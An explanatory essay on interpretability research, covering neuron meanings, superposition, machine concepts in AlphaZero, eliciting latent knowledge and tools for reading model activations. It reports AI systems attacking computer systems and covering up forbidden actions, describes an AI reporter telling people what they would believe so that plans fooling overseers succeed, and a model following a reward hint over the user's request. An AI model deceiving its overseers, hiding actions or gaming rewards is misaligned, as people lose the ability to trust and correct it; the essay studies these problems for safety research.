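Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the older view, argued in October 2026 that it was mostly a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern networks have one understandable function, and proposes that researchers study neurons directly. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

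He now explains the neuron for cats and cars as a detector of V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Some predictions based on this label have been correct for other pictures. The neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

InceptionV1's last layer had seemed especially hard to interpret, because researchers had found almost no neurons there that they could easily understand. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and poor tools for studying it. After design changes that kept the network's size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of room, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. Instead, their neurons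 covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is probably his best evidence, because the two theories predict different results.

Cammarata and colleagues audited Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and they counted these two sides, or poles, separately. They estimate that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots; about 7 percent have two related jobs; and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

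Cammarata interprets a neuron by examining its weaker responses as well as its strongest ones, the text before and after them, and how the neuron developed during training. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have an unrelated function until the researchers noticed that it was predicting the word "boat". A tool that analyzed only the preceding text had missed this. Another neuron responded to "pr", to some apparently random web addresses and to some Bengali. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes Cammarata's solution, which was to decode the addresses and look for "pr" words in them. The Bengali also made sense once Cammarata translated it.

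Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only through "diy", so the neuron could be counted as having one meaning or three.

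Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He also thought several of the examples still looked polysemantic. A person who tries hard enough can find something in common among almost any set of examples. The V-shape label is less open to this objection because it also fits pictures that nobody used to come up with it. The audit would be more convincing if each label had to pass a similar test.

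The OpenAI project in 2023, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz points out that this figure isn't directly comparable with the headline figure of 90 percent. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), a report in the Hindustan Times, gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023, and found that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. A difference between models can't explain that increase, but the tools and the standard for success had both changed.

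Cammarata's case is also stronger against polysemantic neurons than against superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats the two as separate ideas. Two concepts with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) both affect each of two neurons but don't interfere with each other, so the neurons are polysemantic without superposition. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which pass information to later layers through a list of only 1,600 numbers. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the concepts would have to share space in that list. Researchers who read the neurons could avoid much of this problem, but those who train probes on the list could not.

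So the older view was probably too pessimistic about neurons, at least in large modern models, but nobody has shown that networks have no superposition anywhere. Nanda's more practical worry is that even if we understand most of a network, something important could be hidden in the rest. A neuron with a harmless meaning could still contribute to a dangerous plan when it is active together with another neuron.

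### Concepts split and merged

Whichever unit researchers choose, its boundaries may differ from those of human concepts. The word "green" covers both grass and 00FF00, but the model Goel and colleagues studied had separate features for the name and the code. They also found a feature that at first seemed to be about blue but represented red, green and blue together, as the three values in a colour code. The V-shape neuron groups some cats with some cars. Kirchner's sparse autoencoder split the idea of a repeated word 50 ways.

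A phrase such as "green as a colour code" can still describe a feature that has no single English word, but these mismatches make one-to-one matching the wrong goal. A safety team looking for deception may need a dozen features, some of which also help the model write fiction or play poker. Cammarata suspects that the parts of a network that produce deceptive behaviour have their own finer structure, which matters for safety and which researchers will miss if they look only for "deception".

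*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal standard for labels. It defines a concept as a set of descriptions paired with exactly the objects that satisfy all of them. A translation is sound if the translated descriptions apply to the same objects, as "black" and "noir" do. By this standard, "green" fails as a label for the colour-code feature because it also applies to grass. However, nobody can check every object, since there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of even ten by ten pixels.

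### Finding only what one looks for

A supervised method, which learns from examples that people have labelled, returns its best direction for any labels it is given. Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, so they got 171 vectors. They say the same procedure could find many other concepts, including ones that don't readily apply to a language model, such as hunger. The result therefore can't show that Claude divides emotions into those 171 kinds, or that emotions are more basic to it than anything else. Tests of whether the model uses the vectors matter because we wouldn't expect an arbitrary list of words to pass them.

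Experiments sometimes overcome this bias and find things nobody was looking for. While looking for a lasting record of a speaker's feelings, the same researchers found a representation of "deflected" emotion, which was active when a character stayed outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. Sparse autoencoders and direct reading of neurons leave more room for unexpected findings, because nobody supplies a list of concepts beforehand. But a person or a language model still has to write the labels, and will tend to use existing words. If a feature has no human equivalent, the labeller may give it the nearest familiar name or set it aside as noise.

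Features can also be too rare or faint for these methods to detect. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, a founder of the field, as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Cammarata is more hopeful, and argues that understanding each neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain, as in a crossword.

### From complete maps to practical tools

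Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress by experiment. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on December 3 that over the past year the team had turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

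Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to this. The team still works on reading concepts from activations. One of its recent tools, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts represented at an intermediate layer by estimating how a change there would affect the model's output on average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version in *Circuits Updates* that discards the noisiest of these estimates and is better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

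Detecting deception and explaining it require different evidence. To detect deception, a monitor needs a correctly labelled pattern that carries the information, even if the model doesn't use it. An investigator who wants to know why a model deceived someone has to show that the model used the pattern. For that purpose, a probe with 94 percent accuracy could be less helpful than a single feature whose removal stops the behaviour.

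## Machine concepts that have no human word

To show that a model has a concept people lack, researchers need a record of what people already know. Chess has an unusually good one because players have been writing down their games for centuries. Chess programs also now play far better than any human.

### What AlphaZero shares with human players

AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes to detect more than a hundred human chess concepts in its network, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. By the end of AlphaZero's training, the probes could detect many of these concepts accurately. The piece values implied by the program's evaluations also came to roughly match those that human players use.

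This is better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than the results from image networks, which learn from photographs that people chose to take. But AlphaZero and human players share the rules of chess, and the rules largely determine that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

Most of the human concepts emerged in the first half of the network. In later layers the probes stopped improving, and some got worse. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations also predicted a conventional chess program's threat scores less accurately. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either choose moves or compute something that wasn't on their list of human concepts. When they split the activations into components without using any labels, they couldn't explain most of the components in the later layers.

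### Extracting a concept nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in that unexplained part. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations, so in each position it selects one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activations that could explain the choice.

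1. Choose positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. These should involve things AlphaZero learned late.
2. Record the activations *z* along the preferred line and along several clearly worse ones.
3. Find a vector *v* for which *v*·*z* is higher at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the worse lines. Keep the total size of its entries as small as possible, which makes most of them zero.
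4. Discard the vector if another network can't learn from it.
5. Discard it if human games already contain the concept.

If the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 0) on the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 1) on a worse one, the vector (1, 0) separates the two lines. Its dot product with the activations is higher on the preferred line at both steps, with 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The researchers also allowed vectors that score lower on the preferred line, since a good plan may work by avoiding something.

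Step 3 proves little by itself, so the filters matter more than the search. One of the layers used has more than 16,000 numbers, and with only a few moves to compare, some vector will nearly always fit.

To test whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues found other positions that met the same condition. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version about the best move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It learned much faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It also did better on random positions, so training on the chosen positions seems to improve play in general as well as teach a particular concept.

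To test for novelty, the researchers tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions in which the activations vary across human games, and then from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many directions they used. Fewer than 2 percent of the candidates passed both filters. "Novel" here means poorly represented in human games, not necessarily unknown to humans, since a player might understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

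### Teaching it to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then set out to learn the surviving concepts. Each tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
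|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 percent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if the 13 concepts are the sample, the variation between them implies a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the gain less certain than reported.

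The bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, as one of the student networks did, so the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this but think players at this level already look for such moves. They also gave each player different concepts, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. They describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

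One of the concepts illustrates the difficulty the players faced. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke Black into driving it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose if Black had not moved the pawn. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king.

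The grandmaster called the second idea "not natural", and his score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four. The researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. Yet the grandmaster could explain AlphaZero's moves in ordinary chess terms, such as protecting a pawn or stopping a knight. People lack a name for the grouping, and perhaps a reason to group these positions at all. A long enough description in existing terms might still capture the concept, so it may be unfamiliar without being alien.

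### How a missing concept distorts the others

Few subjects have an archive like that of human chess. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that instead uses a model's activations and examples labelled with concepts people already have. The test looks for pairs of known concepts whose relation to each other conflicts with their relations to something else in the model. This conflict is the concept frustration of the title.

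Their example, which resembles Sotala's creatures who had not discovered height, involves people who describe every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. Someone on the equator is about 10,000 kilometres from each. Walking 1,000 kilometres north changes the distances to 9,000 and 11,000, and on the surface one distance always falls as the other rises. But if a traveller tunnels from the equator halfway to the centre of the Earth and measures the distances around the smaller sphere there, both are about 5,000 kilometres. Both distances have fallen because the traveller's depth has changed, and these people have no concept of depth.

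The test compares the signs of the relations between the three concepts, which are frustrated because all three relations are negative. One distance rises as the other falls, and depth has a negative relation with each of them. We might expect two things that both fall when a third rises to rise and fall together, since a negative times a negative is positive.

The strength of the frustration is the size of the product. Suppose the similarity between the two distances is −0.5, and depth has similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 with them. The product of depth's two similarities is 0.2, which has the opposite sign to −0.5, so the frustration is 0.2. If the last similarity were +0.4, the product would be −0.2, the signs would agree, and the frustration would be zero. Frustration only hints that something is missing from the list. It isn't a logical contradiction, since three quantities can easily be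 related in this way.

To apply this to a model, Parisini and colleagues train a second, restricted model that first predicts the known concepts from the activations and then does its task using only those predictions. This gives a direction for each known concept. A sparse autoencoder supplies the unnamed directions, and for each pair of known concepts the researchers choose the unnamed direction that frustrates the pair most.

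One way to compare two directions is to count differences between activations only as far as they affect an unrestricted classifier's answer in borderline cases. Ordinary cosine similarity also counts parts of an activation that may have nothing to do with the task. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but if the answer depends only on the first number, their similarity for the task is −1.

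In 50 simulations of each kind of world, frustration was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one, where depth doesn't affect the other distances. Ordinary cosine similarity couldn't reliably distinguish the two worlds. In another 600 artificial datasets, frustration made the restricted model less accurate and distorted the relations it learned among the known concepts.

The researchers also tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. The second task was telling gulls from terns in photographs, where the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, the frustration between the two known concepts fell when they added the missing concept to the list.

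These results are encouraging but weak. Both differences only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). The missing concepts were also all human ones that the researchers had deliberately left out, and nobody has yet used frustration to find a concept that people didn't have. Because the method picks the most frustrating of many directions, some frustration will probably appear by chance even when the list is complete. The method would also miss a new concept that was unrelated to the known ones, like depth on a flat Earth, or one that fitted neatly with them.

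### Coining new words

Even a successful search of this kind produces only a direction, and people would still need a way to talk about it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose giving machine concepts new names. If researchers call a neuron the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them that it may not.

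Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in existing words may always be able to stand in for a missing word, but they think it would be too clumsy to use. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, for example, would find it hard to develop a further concept such as "houseboat".

One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's list. The training data are prompts that contain the word, each paired with a better and a worse answer. The rest of the model stays the same, so its behaviour can't change unless someone uses the word.

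The method was first used to teach human concepts to Gemma, a small Google model. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten truly random guesses would have a 69 percent chance. A new word for varied answers made Gemma's guesses much more diverse.

To move a concept in the other direction, from machine to human, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the best and worst of them. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were meant to be "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused on safety grounds. This suggests that Gemma gives refusals low scores, which the researchers could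 have learned from the scores without training a word.

### Whether a usable word brings understanding

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that a word can work without anyone knowing what it means. The imaginary word "gloobish", defined as whatever makes an AI's red light flash, has the same problem. One possible solution is to ask the model to define the word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and one-sentence answers. On average, each word moved Gemma's behaviour 92 percent of the way from its usual answers to the training examples.

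They then asked Gemma what the words meant, and tested each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. Long definitions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83 percent of the change on average. The first synonym Gemma gave produced only 25 percent.

Some of the synonyms that worked on models would puzzle a person, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. For example, Gemma suggested "lack" for the new word that produced one-sentence answers, but a person wouldn't guess from "lack" that the word meant brevity. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

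Other synonyms probably reflect the training method. The researchers gave several of the new words the same starting numbers as "single". One of these words made Gemma use "like" more often, and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone", which had almost no effect.

A wrong definition can also pass the test. The long definition of the word for incorrect answers was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words, misspellings or strings of characters. This raised the score for incorrectness even more than the trained word did, but gibberish is not the same as a wrong answer. The test shows whether a definition changes the measured behaviour, which many definitions could do.

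Most of these concepts already have English names, so they can't show whether people could learn a machine's own concepts. The closest to a machine concept was a word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when given five examples in the prompt. The word gives people some control over this property, but they don't learn from it what makes an answer probable under Gemini.

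The grandmasters had no word for AlphaZero's concept, but they could sometimes apply it to a new position without AlphaZero's help. That is better evidence of understanding than having a word that only a model can interpret. A name would still help them discuss the concept and combine it with others.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof makes it easier to check whether an AI's ideas fit existing terms, because every step is written down. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose steps a computer can check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a problem would almost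 certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

So far, the ideas in the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis seem to fit existing terms. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the hardest part using established tools of number theory, including long chains of theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof may be new mainly in how it combines existing ideas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who isn't a mathematician, used software to roughly sort the steps of five proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12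 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined different fields.

Lean also requires every new definition to build on earlier ones, so everything in the proof can be described in existing terms, however long the description. That doesn't reveal how Claude represented the ideas while it was looking for the proof, or make the proof easy to understand. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Mathematicians may well coin new concepts in the process, each standing for a stretch of argument that is now too long for anyone to keep in mind.

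## Whether the machine reports what it knows or what we would say

A computer could check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line, but most of what an AI knows can't be checked that way. When people ask an AI about something they can't follow themselves, it can translate what it knows into their terms, or it can predict what they would conclude and tell them that. The second becomes easier as its model of people improves.

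### A diamond and a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory. Latent knowledge is information that a system uses but doesn't report. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for the owner to operate. A network called the predictor receives camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People judge some of the predicted videos, another network learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI chooses the plan whose video looks best.

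Some plans would fool the camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the lens. The video would look perfect, but to predict it, the predictor must have represented the screen somewhere in its calculations. The engineers therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases people can judge confidently and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

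Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator answers using the predictor's internal states that correspond to human concepts. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator can look up where the diamond is and check whether that point is inside the vault. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

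| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and holds up a crooked photograph | An obvious photograph | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

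More training data of the same kind would not separate a reporter that says what the AI knows from a human simulator, which says what people would say, because both would give the same answers. If people label even a few cases wrongly, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes. The AI would then search for plans that get good answers from the simulator, and a plan that fools people would get them.

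A system trained on human text has already learned much of what a human simulator needs. This gives some support to Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to avoid human models, since an AI without one would have more difficulty reporting what we would say instead of what it knows.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would produce the direct translator in every possible case. They reject a method if they can describe one coherent case, however unlikely, in which it would produce a human simulator. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

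One approach is to collect better labels from people who plan break-ins, because the planner knows what happened even if everyone watching is fooled. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The planner exploits one of them, while a viewer checks for three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer will give wrong answers in training. But a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks for all 100 would answer correctly in training and still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

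AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but turning what a network has learned into science that people can follow may be much harder than training it to predict well. Christiano and colleagues compare a future AlphaFold that only predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why. People could try to adopt the predictor's model of the world, but it might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond. They would then face the problem of ontology identification again.

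Other remedies keep the same labels and penalise some feature that human simulators are likely to have, most obviously complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. Suppose the model of human thinking takes a million numbers to specify, and the dictionary for a small predictor takes 100,000. Penalising complexity would then select the direct translator. But if a far larger predictor needed a dictionary of ten million numbers, the same penalty would select the human simulator, whose size hasn't changed.

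Penalising computation time looks more promising. The direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the human simulator has to reason about the video from scratch. The penalty fails if the training cases take little reasoning and the predictor is so large that even looking things up in it is slow. Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of training cases might prevent this.

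Engineers could also check whether the reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but in one the fake image slips and the camera records it. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which should make people suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that gives whatever answers will pass the checks. Since people design the checks, the effort needed to pass them depends mainly on how people think, and might not increase with the complexity of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is far from conclusive.

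In early 2022 the centre offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one based on a thief who puts up the screen in one second, then half a second, and so on, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer switches at that point, although the break-in has hardly changed. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's activations barely change. But a predictor might store facts in something like sentences, where inserting "not" changes the activations only slightly but greatly changes what they represent. The direct translator's answers would then change sharply too.

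Some proposals penalise dependence on human beliefs more directly. The human simulator depends on what the finished video will show, while the direct translator can often answer from an earlier stage of the predictor's calculations, so training could penalise reporters that rely on late stages. But a thief could install an undetectable fake image first and decide later whether to steal the diamond. The image would determine what people will believe before the thief decides, so a reporter could avoid the penalty by reporting that belief.

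Training could also penalise a reporter if another network can use its internal workings to predict what people will think. The counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are scrambled so that no other network can use them. Such a simulator could still be simpler than a direct translator, and it is more plausible because the penalty would reward scrambling.

These counterexamples show that good answers on easy questions are weak evidence about the hard ones, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that there is a solution that works in every case.

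### Whether an automatic solution would prove too much

Another argument is that no automatic method could safely extend human concepts from a finite set of easy cases, because such a method could do too much.

1. Suppose a method takes a predictor and some cases that people have labelled correctly, and produces a reporter.
2. The reporter is safe, meaning that it never answers yes when the truth is no. It is also useful, meaning that it answers yes in at least one case outside the labelled set.
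3. Because the reporter is safe, that new answer must be correct, so people can add it to the labelled set.
4. They can then train another predictor and repeat the process. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process stops only when it has answered every case correctly.
5. Some of those cases would make people revise their concepts, and how they revised them would depend on what they value.
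6. The original labels contained no information about values, so it is hard to see how the method could have got these cases right.

If a surgical robot turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. A method that extended "healthy" and "diamond" to such cases would have to account for the reversal mattering for the dog but not for the diamond, and this depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds.

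The best reply is that the vault problem concerns only questions with clear answers. If a thief has taken the diamond, it isn't in the room, whatever anyone values. The reporter could answer "unclear" in unclear cases, and the AI could choose plans that avoid them. On this view, the argument reaches its surprising conclusion by starting with clear cases and later including unclear ones.

Defenders of the argument answer that the reporter would need to know when to stop, and that this also takes knowledge of people's values. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have called the dog healthy without hesitation. This is a difficulty for concepts such as health and harm, but much less of one for whether a camera is showing what is in front of it. The argument also isn't a proof, because nobody has shown that the repeated process would reach every case or that suitable predictors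 would always be available.

The missing information could also come from the predictor. Even if the labels contain no information about values, a predictor that has learned to predict people may represent what they care about. But to get that information, the reporter would have to use the predictor's model of people, as a human simulator does.

### Asking a model about itself

The easiest way to learn about a model's internal state is to ask the model. Developers do this when they have models rate their own confidence or mood. But people have written a great deal about how they feel, so a language model could produce a plausible rating without using information about its own state.

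In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested such ratings on eight models with between one and 27 billion weights. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After each reply, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect later turns. To tell true reports from merely plausible ones, they compared the ratings with probes for the same four states. They had checked the probes by steering: when they pushed a model along a probe's direction, another model could usually tell which of two replies expressed the state more strongly.

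They applied each probe twice, once to the reply before the question and once at the start of the answer. Where the rating and the probe were clearly related, the probe's score before the question explained 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings, and its score at the start of the answer explained 13.6 percent. The question also typically moved the probe's score by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. So we can learn little from the ratings about the state the model was in before anyone asked.

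Steering a model along a probe's direction changed its rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings were not purely made up. But they didn't distinguish the states well, since a rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the other three probes in only nine of the 32 combinations. A model's rating of itself also rose and fell with its rating of the user, nearly as much as with its rating of "the assistant". Larger models' ratings of themselves were more distinct from their ratings of the user, but no closer to the models' state before the question.

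The probes may measure the emotion a reply expresses, which could differ from the model's internal state. The probe after the question may also pick up the number the model is about to give. Both possibilities make it harder to say what the ratings measure, but neither is evidence that they measure the earlier state. The study leaves open whether much larger models do better, and whether a model would answer more accurately if it could reason first.

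### Training another model to read activations

Researchers can also train a second model to describe the first model's activations, instead of relying on the first model's own account. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions in ordinary language about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to do this more generally. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights. It receives activations in place of some of its input text, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

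Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions the original model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. For all three kinds, the right answer came from a text the researchers had. An oracle could therefore do well by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as any reader would, much as a human simulator answers from the video.

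To rule this out, the researchers tested the oracles on information that wasn't in the text. In one test, they used copies of Gemma that had been trained in earlier work to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best previous method that used the model's internals. In another test, the researchers trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for three open-weight models correctly named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for copies without the training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent.

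These results are good evidence that oracles can read more than the text, but most of the answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, so they often answer when they have little basis for it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that about half of some oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a method of asking the oracle several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree. This should remove random errors, but it would not catch a plausible guess that the oracle makes every time.

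An oracle may also fail to report something an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to report deception is weak evidence that there is none. Newer oracles at least receive more input. The recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) supplies activations from every layer and devotes 37.5 percent of the training to user modelling.

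### Descriptions without questions

If researchers ask an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer yes because that would explain why they asked. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by not asking questions. Their method uses two more copies of the model under study.

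1. The verbalizer receives one activation, *h*, and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller.

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the reconstructor's error is 3 and guessing the average gives an error of 10, the score is 0.7. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

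Nobody tells the verbalizer what an activation means in this stage, so it has no human answers to imitate. But when the researchers started with unmodified copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained it to produce Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Its descriptions therefore began as what a reader might say about the text.

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description cited a historical source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. To test whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them or translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with these versions, so it was probably relying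 on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The most convincing check came from the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker before it had good reason to. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A description that was plausible but wrong would probably not have led them to these examples.

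They also edited descriptions. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

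*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that rebuilding an activation from its description shows only that the description identifies it, as a postcode can identify a building without describing it. In the experiment with odd numbers, the added vector may have worked like an extra instruction, so the result shows that the state affects the model's choice but not that it is a belief about rewards.

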